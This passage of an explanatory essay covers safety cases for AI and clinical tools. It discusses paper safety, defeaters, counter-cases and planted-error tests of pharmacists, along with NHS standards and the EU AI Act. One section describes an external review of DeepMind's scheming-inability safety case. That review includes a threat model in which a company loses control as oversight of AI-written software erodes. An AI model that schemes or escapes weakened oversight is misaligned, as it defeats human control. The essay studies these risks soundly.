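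Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for frontier AI on grounds similar to Leveson's. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. The concern is that a researcher whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop asking what would show that it is unsafe.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case *is* a way of collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system retires. In their view, Greenblatt has found a fault in the version that AI researchers adopted, which is mostly used to judge whether a finished model is safe to release. The framework by Clymer and colleagues, for instance, applies to a "deployment window". Bowen and colleagues took the Ministry of Defence's rules to mean that a developer needs to confirm only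 one compelling safety case before "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues question this reading, since the Ministry re-evaluates its equipment until it goes out of service, but they can see how the AI literature might have encouraged it. They warn that safety cases of this kind could become paper safety.

Starting a safety case earlier would let a developer use its findings to change the model, for example by altering its training. But an earlier start does less to address Greenblatt's concern, because a researcher who has spent two years arguing that a model is safe may be more attached to that conclusion than one who has spent two weeks. An estimate of the remaining risk, like those Anthropic publishes in its Risk Reports, leaves the conclusion more open, although the author may still prefer a low number.

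AI researchers usually justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this record doesn't support the use of safety cases in AI if researchers leave out the techniques those industries use. This is a good point, but the record was already weak support. Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote the paper with Feakins, also co-wrote the 2021 paper that found little evidence that safety cases work in those industries.

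### Symbolic compliance

A company can also produce safety documents mainly to show that it has them. Kroll and colleagues call this symbolic compliance, and cite research on firms that met sexual harassment requirements with the bare minimum of documentation. They borrow the phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" for records that staff prepare and never use. In their view, documents about AI systems make people safer only when staff use them to make real decisions, such as whether to release a model. They think a large volume of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none, because it hides the risks that matter.

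The claim that a human reviews the AI's output is especially likely to become paperwork. It is easy to write, and it establishes in advance who will be blamed. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the responsibility when a larger system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a collision. Their example is a nurse who is blamed for missing a chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation. A hospital that blames its pharmacist may never ask whether the pharmacist had time to check 40 prescriptions an hour.

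This is one reason safety cases so easily leave out user adaptation. If a hospital wrote that its pharmacists skim prescriptions, managers would have to pay for more staff or accept slower work, and lawyers would have a document showing that the hospital knew. The hospital avoids both problems by writing that "a pharmacist reviews every prescription".

### Writing down the doubts

Several researchers have tried to build scepticism into how safety cases are written. Hawkins proposes a six-stage method. The safety case's author drafts one level of the argument, looks for challenges to it, decides how to answer them, and carries out the answers before drafting the next level. An independent reviewer then examines the result, and the organisation updates it as the system or its operation changes. Hawkins insists that the author should treat the top-level claim as a proposal to test.

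His own example shows how the argument can still leave out what users do. The top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for "routine use", which a context box defines as following the user's guide. If nurses develop a shortcut that isn't in the guide, the claim remains true because it doesn't cover what they do. The example is deliberately simple, and the method does have a place for arguments about operation. But an author could answer every challenge to this claim without observing how nurses use the pump.

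Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) go further in *Assurance 2.0*. They want safety case authors to search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and to record how they dealt with each one. A defeater can show either that the evidence is too weak for the claim or that the claim is false. Authors also have to mark any gap in a step of the argument with an unsupported claim that amounts to "something missing here", which stays in the diagram as a reminder.

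They also propose a test for evidence. It isn't enough to ask whether evidence *e* fits a claim *c*. The author should also ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they recommend is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. They mostly advise rough judgements over exact numbers.

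At the pharmacy, this test would show that the managers' favourite evidence, a low number of incident reports, is weak. A low number is just as likely if pharmacists skim and notice nothing as if they check carefully, so the measure is about 0. Planted errors are much stronger evidence. Pharmacists who really catch 80% of the errors that the tool misses will catch at least 40 out of 50 planted errors more than half the time, while those who catch only 50% will almost never catch that many, so the measure is close to 1.

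Evidence gathered for one version of a system may not support claims about the next. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers had checked a tool for judging test results against the previous version of a system, and the requirements had since changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, unless more is known about the changes, the earlier check is worth nothing as evidence for the new version. A test of pharmacists from last January has the same weakness if their habits have changed since. A company under pressure may rely on such evidence anyway, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the airliner. The two versions differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed.

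A more adversarial remedy is the counter-case, a full argument that the top claim is false. A separate team can write it, and needs only one strong objection to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby find it hard to say how separate that team should be, since complete outsiders may raise objections that have little to do with the original argument. In 2020 they said the usefulness of counter-cases still needed evaluation.

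Any of these practices can become a routine. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect on a group when the dissent wasn't genuine or the others saw it as a formality. They argue that a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. Engineers warned repeatedly against launching *Challenger* in the cold, and their managers overruled them. In a hospital, the likely failure is more mundane: someone records the defeater "pharmacists may skim", someone else writes "annual training" beside it, and the entry is marked resolved without anyone checking whether the training helps.

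### Checklists and confidence scores

If authors had a standard list of doubts, they would at least not each have to think of skimming on their own. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist of defeaters for arguments that a model can't help with cyberattacks. A list for one danger may not suit another, and a hospital would need its own, with questions about workload, workarounds and new uses. It would also need to revise the list, because people who answer the same questions every year tend to copy last year's answers, and a checklist can make a doubt that isn't on it seem unimportant.

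The same paper tests whether an author can quantify confidence in a whole argument. One small fragment had seven parts that all had to be true, and 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in every part. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%, if the doubts are independent. The authors doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims that involve uncertain future outcomes, but they found that trying to estimate the numbers improved the safety case.

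This arithmetic would cause the most trouble for claims about future behaviour. A hospital might reach 99.3% confidence that its software is the version the developer tested, but it could hardly be that confident that its pharmacists will still be checking carefully next winter. If a manager insists on a high total, the author may be tempted to raise the score by turning the claim about pharmacists into an assumption and leaving it out of the calculation, which would make the safety case less honest. It would be better to use the numbers to find the weakest claim and work on it for the next month.

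### Review by outsiders

Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that people from outside the developer attack its safety cases, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes one such review, of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in total, with little contact with DeepMind. They first read the safety case separately to avoid influencing one another, then worked out for themselves how harm could occur and wrote three counter-cases. They concluded that the safety case had important gaps for a decision with such high stakes, and attributed these more to the state of the field than to DeepMind.

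Between them, the reviewers spotted many of the problems on their first reading, and the more experienced ones spotted more. Two of them later formally weighed the evidence, using the approach Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They valued the discipline but didn't find the results directly useful. This suggests that a hospital with a small budget should pay for experienced people to read independently before paying for elaborate procedure, though a single review can't establish that.

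The reviewers also identified a form of user adaptation in which a company loses control of its AI even though the model has no bad intentions. Engineers begin by giving the model low-risk jobs such as documentation and routine tests. It does them well, so they give it more freedom and watch it less. Eventually it writes most of the new software, and too few people understand the result to notice when something goes wrong. Safety measures that the company designed for its old software may not suit the new software. The reviewers consider this highly plausible wherever oversight is not robust.

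Outsiders can therefore notice that an argument ignores drift. But these reviewers worked from published documents and the history of other industries. They had no way to observe Google's engineers, so they couldn't tell whether drift had begun there or how far it had gone. To find out, a reviewer would need access to the workplace, which a developer or hospital may be much less willing to provide than a document.

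Cost will also push reviews towards routine. If a hospital has 12 AI tools and each needs four person-months of review a year, it must pay four people to review them full-time. Managers will look for a quicker way, and the quickest is to check that every section of the document is present. A reviewer who depends on the hospital for next year's contract has little reason to object. Repetition may also make reviewers complacent, as it can with prescriptions. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in five safety cases may read the sixth less carefully.

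The DeepMind reviewers had no power over the model's release, whereas an offshore regulator can refuse to accept a safety case. Kroll and colleagues describe a way for a company to give internal critics some of that power. Large technology firms set a limit in advance on how unreliable a service may become, and stop launching new features once it passes the limit. Senior managers can usually override the rule, but they have to do so openly and explain themselves afterwards. This works partly because outages cost those firms money. A hospital, by contrast, may never learn which patients a skimmed prescription has harmed, so its reviewer should spend less time with the document and more in the dispensary, with permission to plant errors and the authority to lower the hourly target if the pharmacists miss too many.

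## Keeping the argument true after deployment

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists catch 80% of planted errors in a January test, above the 75% that Claim 3 requires. By June two experienced pharmacists have left, and the others may have begun to skim. The safety case still cites the January result, so its readers can't tell whether the claim is still true.

### Dynamic safety cases

Aviation researchers have worked on a similar problem. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed that engineers keep safety cases up to date for as long as a system operates, so that they can manage risks before an accident exposes them. A later paper, *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment*, describes the aim as checking during operation whether the designers' safety assumptions still hold.

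This goes against the way many engineers think about safety cases. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the traditional view that engineers write a safety case to get a system approved for service and shouldn't need to update it often. On this view, if they have to change the argument once the system is operating, it was invalid to begin with.

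For the pharmacy, the traditional view is partly right. The hospital's top claim covers "as long as the hospital uses the tool", so if pharmacists start skimming in June, the claim was already false in January, even though the January test was accurate. The hospital could instead claim that pharmacists catch at least 75% now, and that it will notice and respond within a stated time if that rate falls below 75%. In January, it could support the first part with a test result and the second with a working procedure for repeating the test.

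UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, popularized the term "safety performance indicator" for the measurements this requires. Each indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case and has a threshold; if the measurement crosses it, somebody must review the claim. The number of prescriptions cleared by five o'clock is an ordinary performance statistic. It becomes a safety performance indicator if, according to the safety case, clearing more than 30 an hour per pharmacist would undermine Claim 3.

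Some researchers want software to update the safety case. *Design-time Specification of DMSC* calls for automated assessment of the safety case during operation, because modern systems can reconfigure themselves. That suits a vehicle that can report which of its sensors are working. But a dispensary has no sensor that measures how carefully a pharmacist reads, so a person has to check. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that safety cases report measurements taken over time under realistic working conditions. Their advice mainly concerns AI systems that carry information from one conversation to the next, but it applies at least as well to pharmacists.

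### An indicator for each assumption

The hospital can ask what it would see if each claim or assumption about people in its safety case stopped being true. For each one, it needs a measurement, a threshold, a person responsible, and an action to take if the measurement crosses the threshold. The table shows some invented examples.

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | What happens next |
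|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists catch at least 75% of dangerous prescriptions that the tool misses | Share of planted errors caught, 50 a month | Below 65% in one month, or below 75% over five months | Chief pharmacist | The hourly target drops to 20 until the cause is clear |
| Each pharmacist reviews at most 30 prescriptions an hour | Hourly count from the software's log | Above 30 on more than two days a month | Operations manager | The hospital brings in another pharmacist |
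| Pharmacists stop every dangerous prescription that the tool flags | Second pharmacist's check of a sample of dismissed flags | One dangerous prescription in the sample | Medication safety officer | The hospital and the developer review the flags |
| Only the weekday dispensary uses the tool | Place and time of each use | Any use elsewhere | Clinical safety officer | That use stops until the hospital has assessed it |

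Hospitals have few examples to follow. El Arab and colleagues found that reviews of clinical AI consistently recommend monitoring, but that there is little agreement on how to monitor, what should trigger action or how to respond when something goes wrong.

The last two columns are the easiest to neglect. If the owner is a junior pharmacist who can't change the hourly target, a bad result will lead only to a reminder to be careful. NHS teams had this problem with hazards that front-line staff had no power to fix. Managers should also agree the action before they see any results, because a lower target is easier to accept in principle than when the queue is long.

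### How many errors to plant

A test with 50 planted errors gives only a rough estimate of *h*, the pharmacists' catch rate on errors the tool misses. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate. If the true rate is 80%, it is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

or about 5.7 percentage points. Pharmacists who really catch 80% will therefore often score 75% or 85%.

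That makes 75% a poor threshold for a single month, even though it is the figure in Claim 3. Pharmacists with a true rate of 80% would fall below it in about 19% of tests, or roughly two false alarms a year. Managers would soon learn to ignore them. With a threshold of 65%, the same pharmacists would set off a false alarm about once in 13 years.

The lower threshold can miss declines that make the top claim false. If *h* is 65%, 14% of dangerous prescriptions get past both the tool and the pharmacists, more than the 10% that the top claim allows. A monthly score of 68% therefore shows only that *h* probably hasn't collapsed, and isn't evidence that the claim holds. To detect a smaller decline, the hospital can combine the last five months of results, which gives it 250 planted errors, and apply the 75% threshold to the total.

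| True catch rate (*h*) | Dangerous prescriptions that get past both | Chance that one month's test falls below 65% | Chance that a five-month total falls below 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | under 1% | about 3% |
| 70% | 12% | 22% | about 96% |
| 50% | 20% | 98% | nearly 100% |

The last column assumes that *h* stayed the same for all five months. After a sudden drop, the total would still include some of the earlier, better months, so the hospital needs both rules.

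The interval between tests also determines how much harm can occur before anyone notices. Three pharmacists who each review 30 prescriptions an hour, eight hours a day, get through about 14,400 in a month of 20 working days. If one in 100 is dangerous, that is 144 a month. At the pharmacists' original catch rate, about 12 of these would get past both checks. If that rate fell to 50% the day after a test, about 29 would, so some 17 extra dangerous prescriptions could leave the pharmacy before the next monthly test. When the hospital chooses the interval, it should say in the safety case whether that number is acceptable, given how dangerous the prescriptions are.

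### Cost, consent and recognisable tests

Reviewing 50 extra prescriptions takes the pharmacists about 100 minutes a month. If another pharmacist spends 20 minutes writing and checking each one beforehand, the whole test takes about 18 hours a month, or 4% of the dispensary's working time. A hospital with 12 AI tools probably wouldn't have enough staff time to test them all this way, and would have to reserve the test for tools where a missed error could kill someone.

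The planted errors have to resemble the ones the tool really misses. The hospital could run the tool on dangerous prescriptions from past years and copy those it fails to flag. This method leaves out errors that nobody discovered, which may be the hardest to catch. The hospital would also have to repeat the exercise whenever the developer updates the model, since a new version may miss different errors.

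Planting errors deceives the staff, and it could endanger patients if a planted prescription reached a ward. The software should therefore reveal the test as soon as a pharmacist stops or releases the prescription, which blocks the drug and saves the pharmacist from phoning a doctor about a patient who doesn't exist. The hospital should tell staff beforehand that it runs such tests, without giving the dates, and agree with them how it will use the results. If managers use the scores to discipline individuals, pharmacists will have good reason to work out which prescriptions are fake and warn one another. Reporting a single score for the whole dispensary reduces that incentive but hides which pharmacists need help, so the hospital might let individuals see their own scores privately.

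Pharmacists may learn to recognise the tests anyway. An invented patient may have a suspiciously short medical record, or the errors may all arrive in the first week of the month. Suppose pharmacists recognise half the planted errors as tests and catch all of those, but catch only 50% of the others. They will score 75%, which passes both thresholds, but 20% of real dangerous prescriptions will get past both checks. The hospital can make the tests harder to recognise by basing them on real records, with the identities changed, and by spreading them over the month. It can also ask pharmacists afterwards which prescriptions they suspected were tests.

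Even a test that nobody recognises changes the work it measures. The tool misses about 58 of the 144 dangerous prescriptions in a month, so a test that adds 50 more unflagged errors nearly doubles the number in the queue. People search more carefully when they find something more often. Monthly tests might therefore keep the pharmacists alert, which would be good for patients, but the scores would overestimate how well they would check if the tests stopped. The hospital would then have to list the tests as a protection in its safety case, and could not cancel them to save money after a good year.

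### Infusion pumps and other clues from logs

Planting errors takes too much effort to do every day, but software records much of what its users do with almost no extra effort. For example, a hospital stores dose limits for each drug in the "library" of a smart infusion pump, which delivers drugs through a drip. The pump warns a nurse who enters a dose outside those limits, but the nurse can often override the warning.

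England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch investigated how hospitals bought and introduced these pumps, and in 2020 it suggested that hospitals write safety cases for them. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) describes what such a safety case might include. After the pumps arrive, the hospital would regularly audit their event logs to see whether staff override warnings more often than expected. To allow that comparison, someone must write down the expected number of overrides in advance.

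A rise in overrides still needs explaining. Nurses may have become careless, or the limits for one drug may be so strict that nurses are right to override them. The hospital could sort the overrides by drug and by time of day. If most involve one drug, the likely cause is the drug library, and if they cluster at the end of long shifts, the likely cause is workload. Sujan and Habli also want the safety case to cover the risk of failing to modify the system, for example by leaving a drug library out of date. An assumption can become false when medical practice changes and the hospital doesn't update its system.

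Overrides can't reveal the pharmacy's main problem, because a pharmacist who releases an unflagged prescription has no warning to override. *Time per review* is more useful. If the average falls from two minutes to one, the pharmacists may be skimming, or they may have learned the software. The hospital can partly tell which by comparing review times for easy and difficult prescriptions. A pharmacist who reads carefully should take longer over a patient on 12 drugs than over a patient on one, so if both take 40 seconds, the pharmacist probably isn't reading either record.

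A hospital can measure how much people edit the drafts an AI tool produces. For example, radiologists often use AI to outline a tumour on a scan and then correct the outline. Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, recommend tracking both how closely the AI's outline matches the reference outline and how long radiologists spend adjusting it. They warn that if the match improves and adjustment time falls while the model stays the same, automation bias may be the cause, since a fixed model shouldn't get better by itself. In daily work the reference is usually the outline the radiologist approved, so if a radiologist approves every outline unchanged, the AI's outlines will match the reference perfectly.

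This would also work for the clinic whose doctors sign AI-drafted letters. But a drop in edits can have innocent causes, such as simpler cases or doctors who no longer change wording they merely disliked. The clinic could count only changes to facts, such as doses and dates, and compare them with the number of factual mistakes a second reader finds in a sample of drafts. If the drafts contain as many mistakes as before but the doctors correct fewer, they are checking less.

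*Use outside the stated purpose* can also leave traces in the hospital's logs. They might show the prescription checker running on a ward at night, or a doctor using it to choose a dose by submitting the same prescription five times with slightly different doses until the flag disappears. Some new uses will be good ideas, and the hospital should assess those instead of simply forbidding them. Other uses leave no trace in the logs, such as a doctor pasting a patient's notes into a chatbot at home. The hospital will hear about these only if staff feel safe mentioning them.

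Most of these clues have at least two plausible explanations, so a hospital shouldn't set a strict rule such as "retrain anyone who takes less than a minute". It would be better to run an extra round of planted errors when the logs change suspiciously. That way the hospital does the extra work of testing when it has a reason to, and doesn't have to guess from the logs what its pharmacists are doing.

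### What the developer, the hospital and the staff each know

The developer of the prescription checker knows which version each customer runs and what changed in the last update. It can test the model on thousands of prescriptions and may notice a fault that appears only once in each hospital. But it can't see that the dispensary lost two pharmacists in the spring, or that the hospital's record system takes 30 seconds to load, which gives staff a good reason not to open it.

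The hospital knows its staffing and can measure *h*, but it usually can't inspect the model and may not learn that an update has made the tool better at catching overdoses and worse at catching drug interactions. The pharmacists know which shortcuts people take and when, but they can't change the hourly target or hire anyone. Managers can, but they may be the last to hear about the shortcuts.

The developer and the hospital therefore need information from each other. Before an update, the developer should tell the hospital which kinds of error the new version catches more or less often, so that the hospital can prepare new tests. The hospital should tell the developer about dangerous prescriptions that the tool missed and flags that pharmacists routinely dismiss. A hospital could write both duties into the contract when it buys the tool, while it still has some bargaining power.

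Developers could also combine results from many customers. If 20 hospitals each plant 50 errors, the combined standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the developer could detect a general decline too small for any one hospital to notice. But the average can hide a serious failure at one hospital. If pharmacists at 19 hospitals catch 80% of the errors and those at the twentieth catch 30%, the average is 77.5%, which would satisfy Claim 3 even though patients at the twentieth hospital would be worse off than if it had never bought the tool.

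When a person uses a chatbot at home, nobody has the hospital's role. The developer can see from conversation logs that someone talks to the chatbot for three hours every night, but not whether that person has stopped meeting friends. It could ask volunteers about this every few months, but the people who have become most dependent may be the least likely to answer frankly.

### The NHS standards

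Since 2009, the National Health Service in England has divided the work of managing health software's clinical risks between developers and hospitals. Manufacturers manage the risks of their products under a standard called DCB0129, and hospitals and other care organisations manage the risks of putting those products to use under its companion, DCB0160. Both have to produce a clinical safety case, as Sujan and Habli explain. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, thousands of people have trained as clinical safety officers, who oversee this work.

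This division is sensible because it makes the hospital responsible for what only it can know, but hospitals have found their part difficult. Sujan and Habli summarise a 2018 study in which Habli, White and others reviewed clinical safety cases that organisations in England had submitted to NHS Digital, the body then in charge of the standards. Many organisations struggled to define what their software did and how it fitted into local clinical work. The investigators of infusion pumps likewise found that the organisations they examined didn't properly understand who would use the pumps, or how the pumps would change existing practice and interact with other computer systems.

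A hospital can't measure drift in how staff use a tool if it can't describe how they will use it on the first day. If it writes in its safety case only that "clinical staff" will use the prescription checker "in accordance with policy", almost any later behaviour will seem to fit. It needs a more definite description, such as three pharmacists each spending about two minutes on a prescription with the patient's record open.

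In 2021 Sujan and Habli reported that compliance with the standards was officially mandatory, but that the NHS enforced them only for systems connected directly to its national infrastructure. They suggested that, at least in the short term, hospitals might benefit more from using safety cases to improve their own services than from treating them as a regulatory requirement. They also cited an Australian report that lists what a successful safety case system needs, including a competent, independent regulator and the involvement of the workforce. Sujan and Habli judged that most health systems didn't meet these criteria.

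NHS England is revising both standards, whose current versions date from 2018. In 11 focus groups held between January and July 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers all wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. They identified AI governance as a gap, wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live, and thought the existing ways of enforcing compliance were insufficient. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

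The law behind the standards is already stronger. Health and care bodies have had to "have regard to" such standards, which leaves some room to depart from them. Since July 2025 the government has been able to issue standards that these bodies must comply with, and since February 2026 it has been able to extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England says the weaker duty still applies to the 2018 versions, but that future revisions are likely to use the new powers. If the revised DCB0160 required every hospital to name an indicator, a threshold and an owner for each assumption about its staff, inspectors could check for all three. They would still need to visit the dispensary to find out whether anyone acted on the results.

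### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also divides responsibility for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many that support medical decisions. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider (the developer or whoever else puts the system on the market) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the system's output.

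Awareness is a modest goal, and it was not enough for the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. A provider might try to comply by adding a "Remember to check" message to the screen, which pharmacists would soon stop noticing. The requirement that people can oversee the system *effectively* supports a stricter reading, in which the provider has to show that its design keeps people checking. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite problem of people rejecting good advice, so a provider that cares only about compliance has some reason to encourage too much scepticism.

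The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires a hospital, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, and suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health or safety. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read each prescription, but the article doesn't say so and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

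Two details could weaken the monitoring. First, the hospital must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which are written by the provider, who can't see the dispensary. If the instructions cover software errors but not how well pharmacists check, the hospital could follow them faithfully and never measure *h*. Second, the hospital must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it deletes them after six months, it will have nothing from the first month to compare with the end of the first year, so it should keep a sample from the early weeks for as long as it uses the tool and privacy law allows.

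These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them without changing either article. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review notes that these products include medical devices. A prescription checker would probably fall under the later date, while the clinic's letter-drafting tool might not count as high-risk at all.

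The duties will generally not apply to systems already on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A change in how people use a system is not a change in its design. A private hospital could install a prescription checker in 2027, its pharmacists could gradually stop checking over the next five years, and Articles 14 and 26 would still not apply to the tool.

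The delay does give hospitals time to prepare, and many need it. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for their obligations. Before installing a tool, a hospital could use the time to measure how well its pharmacists check, since it can't collect that baseline afterwards.

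### What companies tell the public

Patients, investors and researchers can't see a company's internal tests, so they depend on what it publishes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks, including over-reliance. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy but not over-reliance. They estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, so at most about 38% can have acknowledged over-reliance.

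A company may manage a risk well without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing, so these figures don't show how many companies check whether their staff over-rely on AI. Saeri and colleagues counted any statement that recognised the risk as an acknowledgement, even if the company described no response. A patient learns very little from a sentence in an annual report about "the importance of human oversight". The hospital could instead publish the date of its last test with planted errors, the share of those errors its pharmacists caught, and the score at which it would lower the hourly target.
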